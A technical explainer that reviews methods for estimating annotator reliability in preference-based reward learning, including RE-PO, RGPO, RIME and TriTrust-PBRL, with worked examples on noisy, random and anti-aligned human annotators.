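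The real data sets were FaceAge, in which people judged which of two faces was older, and a set of reading passages that people compared for difficulty. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly, according to the actual ages of the people pictured and the passages' standard reading levels.

| | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Annotators | 4,091 | 624 |
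| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Bradley–Terry, everyone equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HBTL, an earlier algorithm for the same scaled model, and HTCV, a version that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. Both algorithms take small gradient steps, alternating between the rewards and the coefficients, whereas BoRaEM solves for each in turn. The results are almost the same, but BoRaEM took 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 for HBTL and 138 for Crowd-BT.

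Learning reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on FaceAge. FaceAge's collectors had already removed careless annotators using test questions with large age differences, which left less for the algorithms to correct. The gain on the reading passages was 1.6 points, and Crowd-BT did best there. The two data sets therefore don't show which model of human error is better.

The researchers then added simulated spammers to FaceAge, each answering about as many questions as a real annotator. Some answered at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the spammers' share rose to 44.4 per cent, BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV gave the best rankings, Crowd-BT came next, and the rankings from plain Bradley–Terry got much worse.

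According to the formula for the value of a pool, spammers who are consistently wrong should do more harm than those who answer at random. Suppose all the real annotators have β = 1 and 44.4 per cent of the crowd are spammers. With equal weights, random spammers reduce the value of the answers to 56 per cent of what the real annotators supply alone, while spammers with β = −1 reduce it to about 2 per cent. Joint estimation can therefore help most when some annotators are consistently wrong.

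### RE-PO

Language models need a different version of this method because no fixed list of items can cover the new answers that keep appearing. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines reliability estimates with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is implicit in how much more probable training has made it.

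RE-PO uses the Crowd-BT model of error. Let p be the probability that the language model currently gives to the recorded preference, and let q be the annotator's reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Training treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. The annotator's new q is the average w of their labels, but in practice q moves a tenth of the way towards that average in each training batch.

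Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards a recorded preference with a strength proportional to 1 − p, whereas RE-PO uses a strength proportional to w − p. For an annotator with q = 0.9, this gives:

| p, the model's probability for the label | w, probability that the label is correct | Push under DPO | Push under RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
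| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that are least plausible under the model, while RE-PO gives them little. When q is above one half, w is larger than p, so a very low w weakens the update but does not reverse it. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a very low w reverses training towards the opposite preference.

Their theorem states that the estimated q converges to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. It assumes unlimited data and a language model whose probabilities already match the true preferences, so it does not show that a model can learn the preferences and the reliabilities together.

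RE-PO was tested with a small language model on copies of a data set in which some labels had been randomly reversed. Its estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, which had been set using another model's labels. Random reversals are exactly the kind of error that RE-PO assumes.

The main experiments used preference data that didn't record who gave each label, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from a single annotator. Its gains there come from discounting individual labels, not from comparing annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate with Mistral-7B from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent.

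That improvement of 7 points depended on the starting value of q, which should not matter according to the theorem. The win rate was 35.5 per cent when q started at 0.9, but between 30.9 and 31.4 per cent when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

Adding RE-PO to IPO, a method that uses a squared loss, produced the largest gain in the unadjusted win rate, also 7 points. RE-PO first converts every loss into a probability, which for IPO results in a logistic loss of the same form as DPO's. The two methods being compared therefore differ in their training objective as well as in how they treat noise.

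MultiPref is a better test of annotator reliability, because it identifies its 227 human annotators. Training on it with RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The experiment had no run with a single q for everyone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating q separately for each annotator.

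### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes RGPO, which estimates reliability before training begins. It does this by comparing annotators who judged the same pair of answers, without input from the language model.

RGPO describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of nine probabilities. The table gives the chance that the annotator votes for answer A, answer B or a tie, depending on which of the three is correct. This can represent habits that a single number can't, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. The method alternates between working out the probable correct answer for each pair and updating the tables.

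Reliable annotators can outweigh a less reliable majority. If one annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time votes for A, and two who are each right 60 per cent of the time vote for B, then, leaving ties aside, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

RGPO drops the pairs that it judges to be ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Each annotator's reliability score is the average of their three chances of being right. The method weights the votes by these scores, calculates an agreement level s between 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity, and multiplies the pair's training loss by

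$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

With the default λ = 1, this weight ranges only from 0.50 to 0.88. A 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, more than half the weight of a unanimous vote. An annotator who votes at random still scores about one third, and so has half as much influence on s as one who scores two thirds. But RGPO gives random votes no weight when it infers the correct answer.

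On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, which alone gave 37.5 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for the agreement weights alone.

RGPO's inferred labels also left 19 per cent fewer pairs for training, because they classed 29 per cent of the pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under a plain vote. Huang and colleagues attribute the faster training to less noisy data, but the time per epoch also fell by 19 per cent, which the smaller data set explains by itself.

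One experiment compared RGPO with a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, to test whether RGPO merely removes doubtful data. The filter reached 36.1 per cent, but it removed only 4 per cent of the annotations, so the comparison doesn't show how a stricter filter would have done.

The largest gains on the other data set, HelpSteer2, are harder to interpret. With the SimPO method, the unadjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 12.3 to 25.6 per cent, but the model had scored 31.6 per cent before any of this training. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its annotators, so RGPO treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator, even though the labels in that position could come from several people.

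RE-PO and RGPO define reliability differently, so their scores are not interchangeable. RE-PO's q is the chance that a recorded preference is correct, whereas RGPO's score also counts how well an annotator recognises ties. For the same 227 MultiPref annotators, most of RE-PO's estimates were close to 1, while RGPO's scores averaged 0.65.

### Is the method circular?

One objection to joint estimation is that it judges annotators by a ranking they produced themselves. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that in their method, an annotator's apparent quality depends on the learner's current ranking. If that ranking is wrong, the annotators who share its mistakes look reliable.

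The circle can be broken when several people answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently. In that case, annotators agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same underlying reward. Suppose every question has two options, the correct one equally likely to be either, and annotators i and j are right with probabilities aᵢ and aⱼ on every question. They agree with probability

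$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Imagine three annotators who are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The first two agree on 74 per cent of the questions, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first annotator,

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

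so a₁ is 0.9, as it should be. (The other solution, 0.1, belongs to the opposite ranking.) Nobody needed to know a single correct answer. Two annotators would not be enough, because 74 per cent agreement fits accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent as well as 98 and 75 per cent.

This reasoning fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose three annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time, but the second copies the first. The same calculation would estimate the first two to be 100 per cent accurate and the third only 58 per cent. The learner would then rely almost entirely on one person's opinion, counted twice. The same can happen without copying, when several people share a bias or one person honestly disagrees with the rest.

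Scoring annotators against a majority vote has a further problem when there are few of them, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. Someone who answers at random alongside two others who are each right 80 per cent of the time will agree with the majority 66 per cent of the time. With four such others, the agreement falls to 58 per cent, and with ten it falls to 51 per cent. If only one person has judged an item, the fitted reward can match their answer, which makes them seem right.

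Even with suitable data, the learner can settle on the wrong ranking if it starts from a poor initial estimate. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with four simulated annotators, running each combination 200 times. The table shows how often the learned ranking ran in the right direction.

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
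| 3 reliable, 1 anti-aligned | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 anti-aligned | 0% | 62.5% |

When the reward function starts at zero and all annotators start with equal trust, every annotator counts equally in the first step, so the majority sets the direction. If the reward function instead starts at large random values, those values already contain a ranking. The learner then starts by giving more weight to annotators who happen to agree with that ranking, and their answers reinforce it. Small random starting values did little harm. When the typical starting gap was at most 0.5, at least 92 per cent of runs with a reliable majority reached the correct result.

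RE-PO starts from a language model that has already had general training, so it can check labels against a standard that did not come from the annotators. This helps when the model's preferences are roughly right. In one example, the instructions allowed only a category number as an answer, but the response labelled as preferred gave the right number and then added a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong solutions. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4 per cent that this label was correct, which seems reasonable.

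But when the model is wrong, the same mechanism can discount annotators for disagreeing with it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could fail if it started from a badly misaligned model, and they did not test that case.

### How many labels does each annotator need?

As with calibration feedback, a few answers give only a rough estimate of β, even if the ranking is perfect. The estimate of 1.386 from 8 agreements in 10 has a standard error of about 0.8. Someone answering at random has about a 5.5 per cent chance of doing at least as well, so about 55 of a thousand people who each gave ten random answers would look like good annotators.

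A perfect record would again make the estimate infinite. When the gap is 1, an annotator with β = 1 has a 21 per cent chance of a perfect record after five answers and a 4 per cent chance after ten.

BoRaEM prevents this with a prior that pulls every β towards zero. With the default strength, 8 agreements out of 10 give a β of 0.90 instead of 1.39, and 10 out of 10 give 1.63 instead of infinity. With 80 agreements out of 100, β is 1.31 instead of 1.39, so the prior matters much less once an annotator has given many answers.

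The need for data also limits how detailed a description of each annotator can be. In RGPO, if an annotator has judged ten pairs and three are ties, only three votes are available to estimate how well they recognise a tie. Huang and colleagues traced most of the reliability scores below 0.4 in MultiPref to annotators who had labelled very few pairs, even though the data set averages 184 labels per annotator.

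When an annotator has given almost no answers, their estimated reliability depends mainly on what the method assumes about newcomers. BoRaEM's prior treats them as uninformative until their answers show otherwise. After one answer at a gap of 1 that agrees with the ranking, β is 0.40. RE-PO starts everyone at 0.9, and a single label can only move that to between 0.81 and 0.91. In a project with many one-time annotators, BoRaEM would therefore largely ignore them and RE-PO would largely trust them, whatever their answers were.

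## What if a source is consistently wrong?

Some annotators do worse than chance. One may have misread the instructions and be marking the clip they like less, while another may want the project to fail. An annotator with β = −1 chooses the worse of two options 73 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 1, and 99 per cent of the time when it is 5. Their answers are as informative as those of someone with β = 1, provided the learner reverses them. An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, so their answers carry no information even when reversed.

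The formula for the value of a pool shows how much this matters. Suppose four annotators each answer 100 comparisons. Three have β = 1, and the fourth is either anti-aligned or random. The table gives the pool's value, measured as before in comparisons by a source with β = 1.

| Treatment of the fourth annotator | Fourth has β = −1 | Fourth has β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted like the others (β̂ = 1) | 100 | 225 |
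| Ignored (β̂ = 0) | 300 | 300 |
| Inverted (β̂ = −1) | 400 | 225 |

Ignoring the anti-aligned annotator instead of trusting them recovers most of the loss, and inverting their answers adds another third. The extra gain from inverting is larger when more of the crowd is anti-aligned. With two reliable annotators and two anti-aligned ones, ignoring the anti-aligned pair gives a value of 200, and inverting their answers gives 400.

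A coefficient that can be negative handles all three treatments at once. Jin and colleagues, who developed the HBTL ranking algorithm, model an adversary as someone who scores each item as a constant minus its true score, which is equivalent to a negative β. The size of β then measures accuracy, and its sign shows whether the person is adversarial. The learner can fit one number per annotator instead of testing every possible list of adversaries. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, 2021) also estimated each trainer's reliability and reported that an agent could gain information from adversarial trainers.

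Other methods assume that no source is consistently wrong. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses the same error model as Jin and colleagues but requires every coefficient to be positive. If an annotator is anti-aligned, the method can at most set their coefficient close to zero, which amounts to ignoring them.

### Correcting labels one at a time

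Many methods for noisy feedback look for bad labels instead of bad annotators. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, compare each label with the current reward model. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. If the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.8, say, then a reversed label can have a probability of at most 0.2, so a low p is a reason for suspicion. RIME sorts the labels by p:

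- It keeps labels whose p is above a moving threshold. The threshold is lenient early in training and becomes stricter later.
- It reverses labels whose p is below 0.001.
- It drops everything in between.

In the tests, a simulated teacher answered a random 30 per cent of the questions wrongly. RIME reached an average return of 741 on Walker-Walk, against 431 for PEBBLE, a widely used system that learns from comparisons and treats every label as correct. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, RIME succeeded 80 per cent of the time and PEBBLE 22 per cent. When RIME did not reverse the most suspicious labels, its average return fell to 693 and its success rate to 51 per cent, although the results varied a lot between runs.

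Two related methods also work on individual labels. MCP (Heo et al., 2024) trains on blends of several comparisons so that one bad label has less effect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers and fits them with a penalty that favours having few of them.

These methods suit mistakes scattered across the data. An anti-aligned annotator's mistakes are frequent and concentrated in one source, since one such annotator among four supplies a quarter of the labels. RIME would reverse one of those wrong answers only if the reward model already gave it less than a one in a thousand chance, which takes a reward gap of about 7. It would either drop the rest, which discards usable evidence, or keep them, which trains the reward model in the wrong direction.

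Recording who gave each label can help a learner identify annotators who are consistently wrong. Cheng and colleagues asked five students from unrelated subjects to compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to learn backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but their method, RIME, still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels. A 40 per cent error rate could come from five people who are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, or from three who are always right and two who are always wrong. Each answer is weak evidence in the first case, but in the second every answer is reliable evidence if the learner can identify who gave it and reverse the answers from the two who are always wrong.

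### How TriTrust-PBRL learns whom to invert

TriTrust-PBRL, the method by Hosseini and colleagues that appeared earlier in the walking task, learns each annotator's trust value α by gradient descent while it trains the reward network. Write dᵢ for the current reward gap in answer i, positive if the annotator chose the option that the learner ranks higher and negative otherwise. One step then changes the trust value by

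$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta \sum_i d_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\alpha d_i)\big]$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the logistic function. When α is close to zero, the bracket is about ½ for every answer, so the step depends on the sum of the signed gaps. Consider ten answers, each with a gap of 1:

- If the annotator agrees with the learner on eight, the sum in the formula is ½ × (8 − 2) = 3, and trust goes up.
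- If they agree on five, the sum is 0, and trust stays where it is.
- If they agree on two, the sum is −3, and trust goes below zero. From then on, the learner treats each of their answers as evidence for the opposite one.

If a random annotator's trust starts above zero, it drifts back towards zero. At α = 0.5, five agreements and five disagreements sum to −1.2, because the bracketed term is larger for an answer that contradicts the model's prediction than for one that confirms it. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the average step moves trust towards zero from any starting value, whatever the spread of the gaps, as long as the answers are unrelated to the reward.

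In practice they pass α through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1, before dividing by the largest value in the crowd. Without a bound, the trust in a very consistent annotator can keep growing until a few of their mistakes dominate reward training. The hyperbolic tangent limits this growth, so raising α from 2 to 3 increases the trust only from 0.96 to 0.995.

The method also updates the reward and the trust values separately, holding the trust values fixed while it updates the reward and the reward gaps fixed while it updates the trust values. It does this because each annotator's loss gets extra weight in proportion to the size of their trust. If the learner could adjust that weight to reduce the reward loss, it would shift weight towards annotators whose answers are easy to predict, and a careful annotator who happened to get the hardest pairs would lose influence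 for that reason alone. The trust update therefore leaves the weights out.

### Two opposite rewards that fit equally well

The trust update assumes that the current ranking is roughly right. If the ranking is upside down, reliable annotators appear to be wrong most of the time, and the same update gives them negative trust. The answers can't expose the error, because

$$(-\alpha)\,\big[(-R(A)) - (-R(B))\big] = \alpha\,\big[R(A) - R(B)\big]$$

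Flipping the signs of the reward function and every trust value together leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so the identifiability theorem cannot determine which signs are correct.

For example, suppose three annotators say that a robot should go left and one says it should go right. Perhaps left is better and the fourth annotator is consistently wrong, or perhaps right is better and the other three are. Both explanations predict the same answers to every further question, but a robot trained on the second would do the opposite of one trained on the first.

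Methods that require positive coefficients don't have this problem, since they exclude the second account in advance. Methods that can invert an annotator's feedback therefore require some other basis for choosing between the accounts.

One such reason is that most people try to give the right answer. If each annotator independently has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, three aligned annotators and one anti-aligned are 81 times as likely as the reverse (0.9³ × 0.1 against 0.1³ × 0.9). The 90 per cent figure is an assumption about people that the comparisons can't confirm. If three of the four are in fact anti-aligned, the same reasoning gives odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward.

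### Letting the majority choose

TriTrust-PBRL has no explicit prior of this kind, but it gets a similar effect by starting with a zero reward and equal trust in every source, so the majority determines the direction in which the reward is learned. Hosseini and colleagues make the starting reward zero by setting the last layer of the reward network to zero.

In the simulations described earlier, this starting point led to the correct sign in every run with three reliable annotators and one anti-aligned annotator. Trust in those runs averaged 0.84 for the reliable annotators and −0.84 for the anti-aligned one. With one reliable annotator and three anti-aligned ones, no run reached the correct sign.

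With a large random starting reward, the rates were 36 and 62.5 per cent. Reversing the true reward turns one crowd into the other, so these rates mean that the learner sided with the minority in more than 60 per cent of runs. If it had merely trusted whoever happened to agree with the random ranking, that figure should have been near 50 per cent. When the starting gaps were about four times larger, the learner sided with the minority in more than 80 per cent of runs.

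The normalisation may be part of the reason. Trust starts at 0.01, and dividing by such a small number makes the first trust updates about a hundred times larger. With large gaps, those updates could push every annotator's trust below zero before the answers have had any effect on the reward, and training would then fit the reward to the reverse of what most annotators want. The problem is avoidable because a typical neural network starts with smaller gaps, and with those the majority nearly always won.

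Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mixture of reliable, random and anti-aligned annotators in a crowd of ten, with 100 runs for each. Starting from a zero reward, the method switched sharply from the right sign to the wrong one once anti-aligned annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Random annotators did not count towards either side, so a "reliable majority" need not be more than half of the crowd. In a crowd of four with two reliable annotators, one random and one anti-aligned, every run found the correct sign.

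Counting the annotators on each side predicts the outcome in these tests because all of them label equally many pairs, and the reliable and anti-aligned ones are equally consistent. A source's initial pull on the reward is proportional to n·β, as derived earlier. Suppose three annotators with β = 1 give 100 answers each and one with β = −1 gives 400. If training draws at random from all the answers, the adversary has a stronger pull than the other three combined and is likely to determine the sign of the reward.

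### Annotators who are wrong only some of the time

Two further tests used a less extreme anti-aligned annotator, again alongside three reliable ones. In the first, the annotator's β was −0.5 or −0.25 instead of −1. The method found the correct sign in every run and gave the annotator negative trust in proportion to their β. Weakly anti-aligned answers therefore still contributed, but with less weight.

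In the second test, the annotator gave adversarial answers with a probability of 25 or 50 per cent and reliable ones otherwise. The sign was again correct in every run, but trust in the annotator ended slightly positive at 25 per cent and close to zero at 50 per cent.

These are sensible values. Someone who switches between β = 1 and β = −1 with equal probability is right half the time, so their answers carry no information about the reward unless the learner can tell when they switched. Someone who is adversarial a quarter of the time still chooses the better option 62 per cent of the time when the options' rewards differ by 1. Neither is wrong more often than right. An adversarial probability above 50 per cent would have tested whether the method inverts the answers of someone who is adversarial most of the time but not always.

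### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots using four annotators, three with β = 1 and one with β = −1. Each annotator labelled a different set of pairs. The comparison included PEBBLE, RIME, MCP and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that served as an upper limit because it had access to the true reward.

In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for SAC. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and the success rates of PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a return of about 800, close to SAC's, and none of the other three earned more than 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

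The differences were smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random. All the methods learned Sweep-Into to some extent, and TriTrust-PBRL overtook RIME only after a slower start. This fits the table at the beginning of the section, in which equal trust in a random annotator does much less harm than equal trust in an anti-aligned one. A random annotator also gives about half as many wrong labels as an anti-aligned one.

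Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for annotators who are systematically wrong. None of the three rival methods uses the annotator's identity. The tests therefore show that knowing who gave each label helps, but they don't show how much better it is to invert an adversary's labels than to ignore them.

A study of the walking task better tests whether the method learns from an anti-aligned annotator or merely ignores it. The study used five annotators and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons. With 500 comparisons, two reliable annotators and three random ones produced an average return of 263. Replacing one random annotator with an anti-aligned one raised the return to 533, which would be hard to explain if the method merely ignored the anti-aligned annotator. Across four such pairs of crowds, the average gain was 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000,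 and it had disappeared by 3,000. The evidence is thin because each crowd had only five runs and one of the four pairs showed the opposite effect.

Crowd-BT's model of error can also invert an annotator, without using signed trust. In this model, an annotator reports the expected answer with probability q, and when q is below one half, their answers count as evidence for the opposite. Hosseini and colleagues tested a version of the model on the walking task, with the same reward network and with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one adversary. Its return levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL. But the simulated annotators followed the scaled model, in which mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options grows. The test therefore favoured TriTrust-PBRL, which assumes the scaled model, and can't show which method would do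 better with people.

### The cost of a wrong inversion

The TriTrust-PBRL experiments used only simulated annotators, each with a fixed tendency to be right, random or wrong, so the results don't show how often real annotators are anti-aligned. That frequency affects whether inversion is worth the risk. If the learner mistakenly inverts a reliable annotator in a pool of four, the pool's value falls from 400 to 100, compared with 300 if it mistakenly ignores that annotator.

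Such mistakes are likely when annotators give few answers. A moderately reliable annotator with β = 0.5 who answers ten questions with a gap of 1 has a 13 per cent chance of getting fewer than half of them right. A learner that fits β to those answers alone would then invert that annotator's answers. In the TriTrust-PBRL tests, each annotator gave at least 100 answers, but a project with many occasional annotators would need a prior like BoRaEM's, which pulls β towards zero.

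### Fixing the sign from outside

The reliable-majority condition is easier to remove. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that future work could use external anchors, which are information about the reward that does not come from the annotators. A designer could check whether the learned reward ranks a robot that walks above one that falls over, and reverse the reward and all the trust values if it doesn't. If the learned reward orders 80 per cent of pairs correctly when its sign is right, a majority vote over 11 pairs with known answers would identify the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time, assuming its errors on those pairs are independent.

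Such a check would have corrected the runs with three anti-aligned annotators. By symmetry with the opposite crowd, these runs had learned the right ranking in reverse, so flipping it would have raised their success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Calibration feedback can also determine the sign of β, because it uses questions with known answers. A person who gets 5 of 20 calibration questions right at a gap of 1 has an estimated β of log(5/15), or −1.1, however the rest of the crowd answers.

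An anchor settles only the overall sign of the trust given to a source. It doesn't help with an annotator who answers honestly about most behaviour but lies about one kind, such as how close a robot may come to people. The trust estimated for that person would stay positive because most of their answers are right, and their lies would get the same weight as their honest answers.

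## Is low reliability noise, ignorance or disagreement?

A low coefficient shows that an annotator's answers do not follow the pooled ranking closely, but not why. Suppose three annotators each answer 100 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1.

- Ana is careless. She gets 69 right, and her mistakes are spread over every topic.
- Ben is a nurse. Half the questions are about medicine, where he is right 88 per cent of the time, and half are about law, where he guesses.
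- Carla always picks what she wants, but she likes long answers and most of the others like short ones. On the 31 questions that turn on length, she picks the option that the pooled ranking puts second.

The best-fitting β is log(69/31), or 0.80, for all three, but Ana's answers deserve less weight on every topic, while Ben's deserve a lot on medicine and none on law. Carla made no mistakes, so giving her answers less weight is a decision about whose wishes count.

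Overall rates of disagreement also combine noise, ignorance and differing values. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time in earlier projects that assumed a single teacher. It treats this disagreement as a matter of rationality and expertise, and leaves differing values to social choice theory.

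### People who know only some of the answers

Using one β for Ben wastes much of what he knows. Suppose he and a lawyer with the opposite strengths each answer 100 medical questions. Ben has β = 2 on these and the lawyer has β = 0, so by the earlier formula the pool is worth 400 comparisons if the learner uses these values. If it uses β = 0.80 for both, the lawyer's guesses count as much as Ben's answers, and the pool is worth only 200.

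Researchers have long modelled annotators whose accuracy depends on the question. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* did this for ordinary classification in 2010. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* similarly estimated how skilled each demonstrator was in different parts of the environment.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, applied the idea to comparisons of trajectories. They replaced each annotator's β with a function of the two trajectories being compared:

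$$\beta_i(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \exp\!\left(-\big\lVert\, b\,\big([g(\tau_1), g(\tau_2)] - c_i\big) \big\rVert^2\right)$$

Here g(τ) gives the features of trajectory τ on which expertise depends, cᵢ is the centre of annotator i's expertise, and b sets how quickly that expertise declines with distance from cᵢ. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but without it β would grow with distance. The result replaces β in the usual choice rule.

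Suppose there is one feature, b is 1, and four annotators have their centres at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first annotator has β = 1 for two trajectories at 0, but only 0.14 for two trajectories at 1. If one trajectory is at 0 and the other at 3, no annotator's β exceeds 0.007. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call this an inter-domain query, because it falls outside everyone's expertise.

They tested the model with four simulated annotators and PEBBLE, the comparison-based system from the previous section. Asking the annotator with the highest β for each question, instead of a random one, raised the average return over five runs from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole. The gain on walking is about seven times its standard error, but the gain on balancing is less than twice its own, so the evidence for the second gain is much weaker.

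Choosing pairs of similar trajectories, to avoid inter-domain queries, raised the return to 950 on walking but lowered it to 580 on balancing. The researchers suspect that queries about similar trajectories were often uninformative. A more basic problem is that, without any queries comparing trajectories from different domains, a learner gets little direct evidence about how to trade one domain off against another.

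These experiments show how much expertise could help a learner that already knows who has it. The learner received the true β values, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be available for real people, and used them only to choose whom to ask. According to their description of the training loss, the reward model used the same β̂ for every answer, so the experiments did not test whether weighting answers by topic helps.

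### Estimating expertise from the answers

Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) took up the estimation problem in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their method learns a neural reward function together with a coefficient βᵢ(s) that depends on both the annotator i and the situation s:

$$P_i(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_i(s)\,[r(s,a) - r(s,b)]\big)}$$

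The data are existing comparisons in a contextual bandit, a setting where the learner sees a situation and makes one choice, which doesn't affect later situations.

This extra freedom brings back the scale ambiguity, separately for each situation. If everyone's β on legal questions doubles while the reward gaps on legal questions halve, the predicted answers stay the same. That isn't a problem for a contextual bandit, because halving every gap in a situation doesn't change which option is best there. But it is a problem for a robot that adds up rewards across situations, because the totals depend on the relative size of rewards in different situations.

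The sign is a bigger problem. If βᵢ(s) could be negative, the learner could flip the sign of every βᵢ(s) on legal questions, reverse its ranking of legal answers, and fit the data equally well. Czempin and colleagues rule this out in their main setting by assuming that nobody is adversarial and that expertise is never negative. They also use a trusted subset of the data to decide which version of the trained model to keep, so the method does not rely on the crowd's answers alone.

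Deep Crowd-BT, by Zhang and Kashima (2022), estimates reliability separately for each comparison. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it uses the annotator's identity, other people's labels for the same comparison and the current reward prediction.

All such methods need more data per person. An annotator who gives 100 answers spread over ten topics gives only ten per topic, which allows only a rough estimate of β. Sharing information between similar topics or similar people reduces this problem but requires assumptions about which topics and people are similar.

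### Reliability as a function of context

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, share information between people. Their coefficient depends on a list of facts x about the context, such as an annotator's age:

$$r(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a), \qquad \beta(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^{\top}\psi(x)$$

The features φ, ψ₀ and ψ are known, and the learner estimates θ and γ. The product of β(x) and the reward gap goes into the usual formula for comparisons. For example, if ψ₀ = 1 and ψ is years of experience, β is 1 + γ × years. A new annotator then has β = 1 by definition, which fixes the scale of everyone else's β.

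The known part ψ₀ also fixes the sign. Reversing the reward would require a new annotator with β = −1, which the model does not allow. So ψ₀ does the job of the outside anchor in the previous section, and the designer has to get it right. (It also has to be something that ψ cannot reproduce. If ψ contained a constant as well, the scale would be free again.)

The learner alternates between a small step on θ and a small step on γ. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the estimates approach the true values if they start close enough to them and if the two sets of parameters don't interact too strongly. They go on to derive a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reward of an answer:

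$$\hat\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a) \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^{\top} S^2\, \phi(s,a)}{n}}$$

S² is the estimated variance of θ̂, scaled by the number of comparisons n. It comes from inverting the information the data contain about θ, after subtracting the part used to estimate γ. The intervals are therefore wider than they would be if everyone's reliability were known.

The intervals can help in choosing the best of several candidate answers. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 2.0, give or take 1.5, and answer B has 1.6, give or take 0.3. The usual rule picks A. Liu, Lu and Sun's cautious rule compares the lower ends of the intervals, 0.5 and 1.3, and picks B. They prove that the expected reward lost under this rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

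In simulations, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true parameters about as often as they should:

| Comparisons | Share of intervals containing the true value | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 2.55 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 1.64 |
| 600 | 95.2% | 1.26 |

The simulated crowd was difficult because β(x) was negative whenever x was, so half the answers came from anti-aligned annotators. But the learner knew ψ₀ exactly, and ψ₀ had the right sign for every annotator. The intervals were also wide enough that a typical one would include zero even with 600 comparisons, since the true parameters all lay between 1/4 and 1/2.

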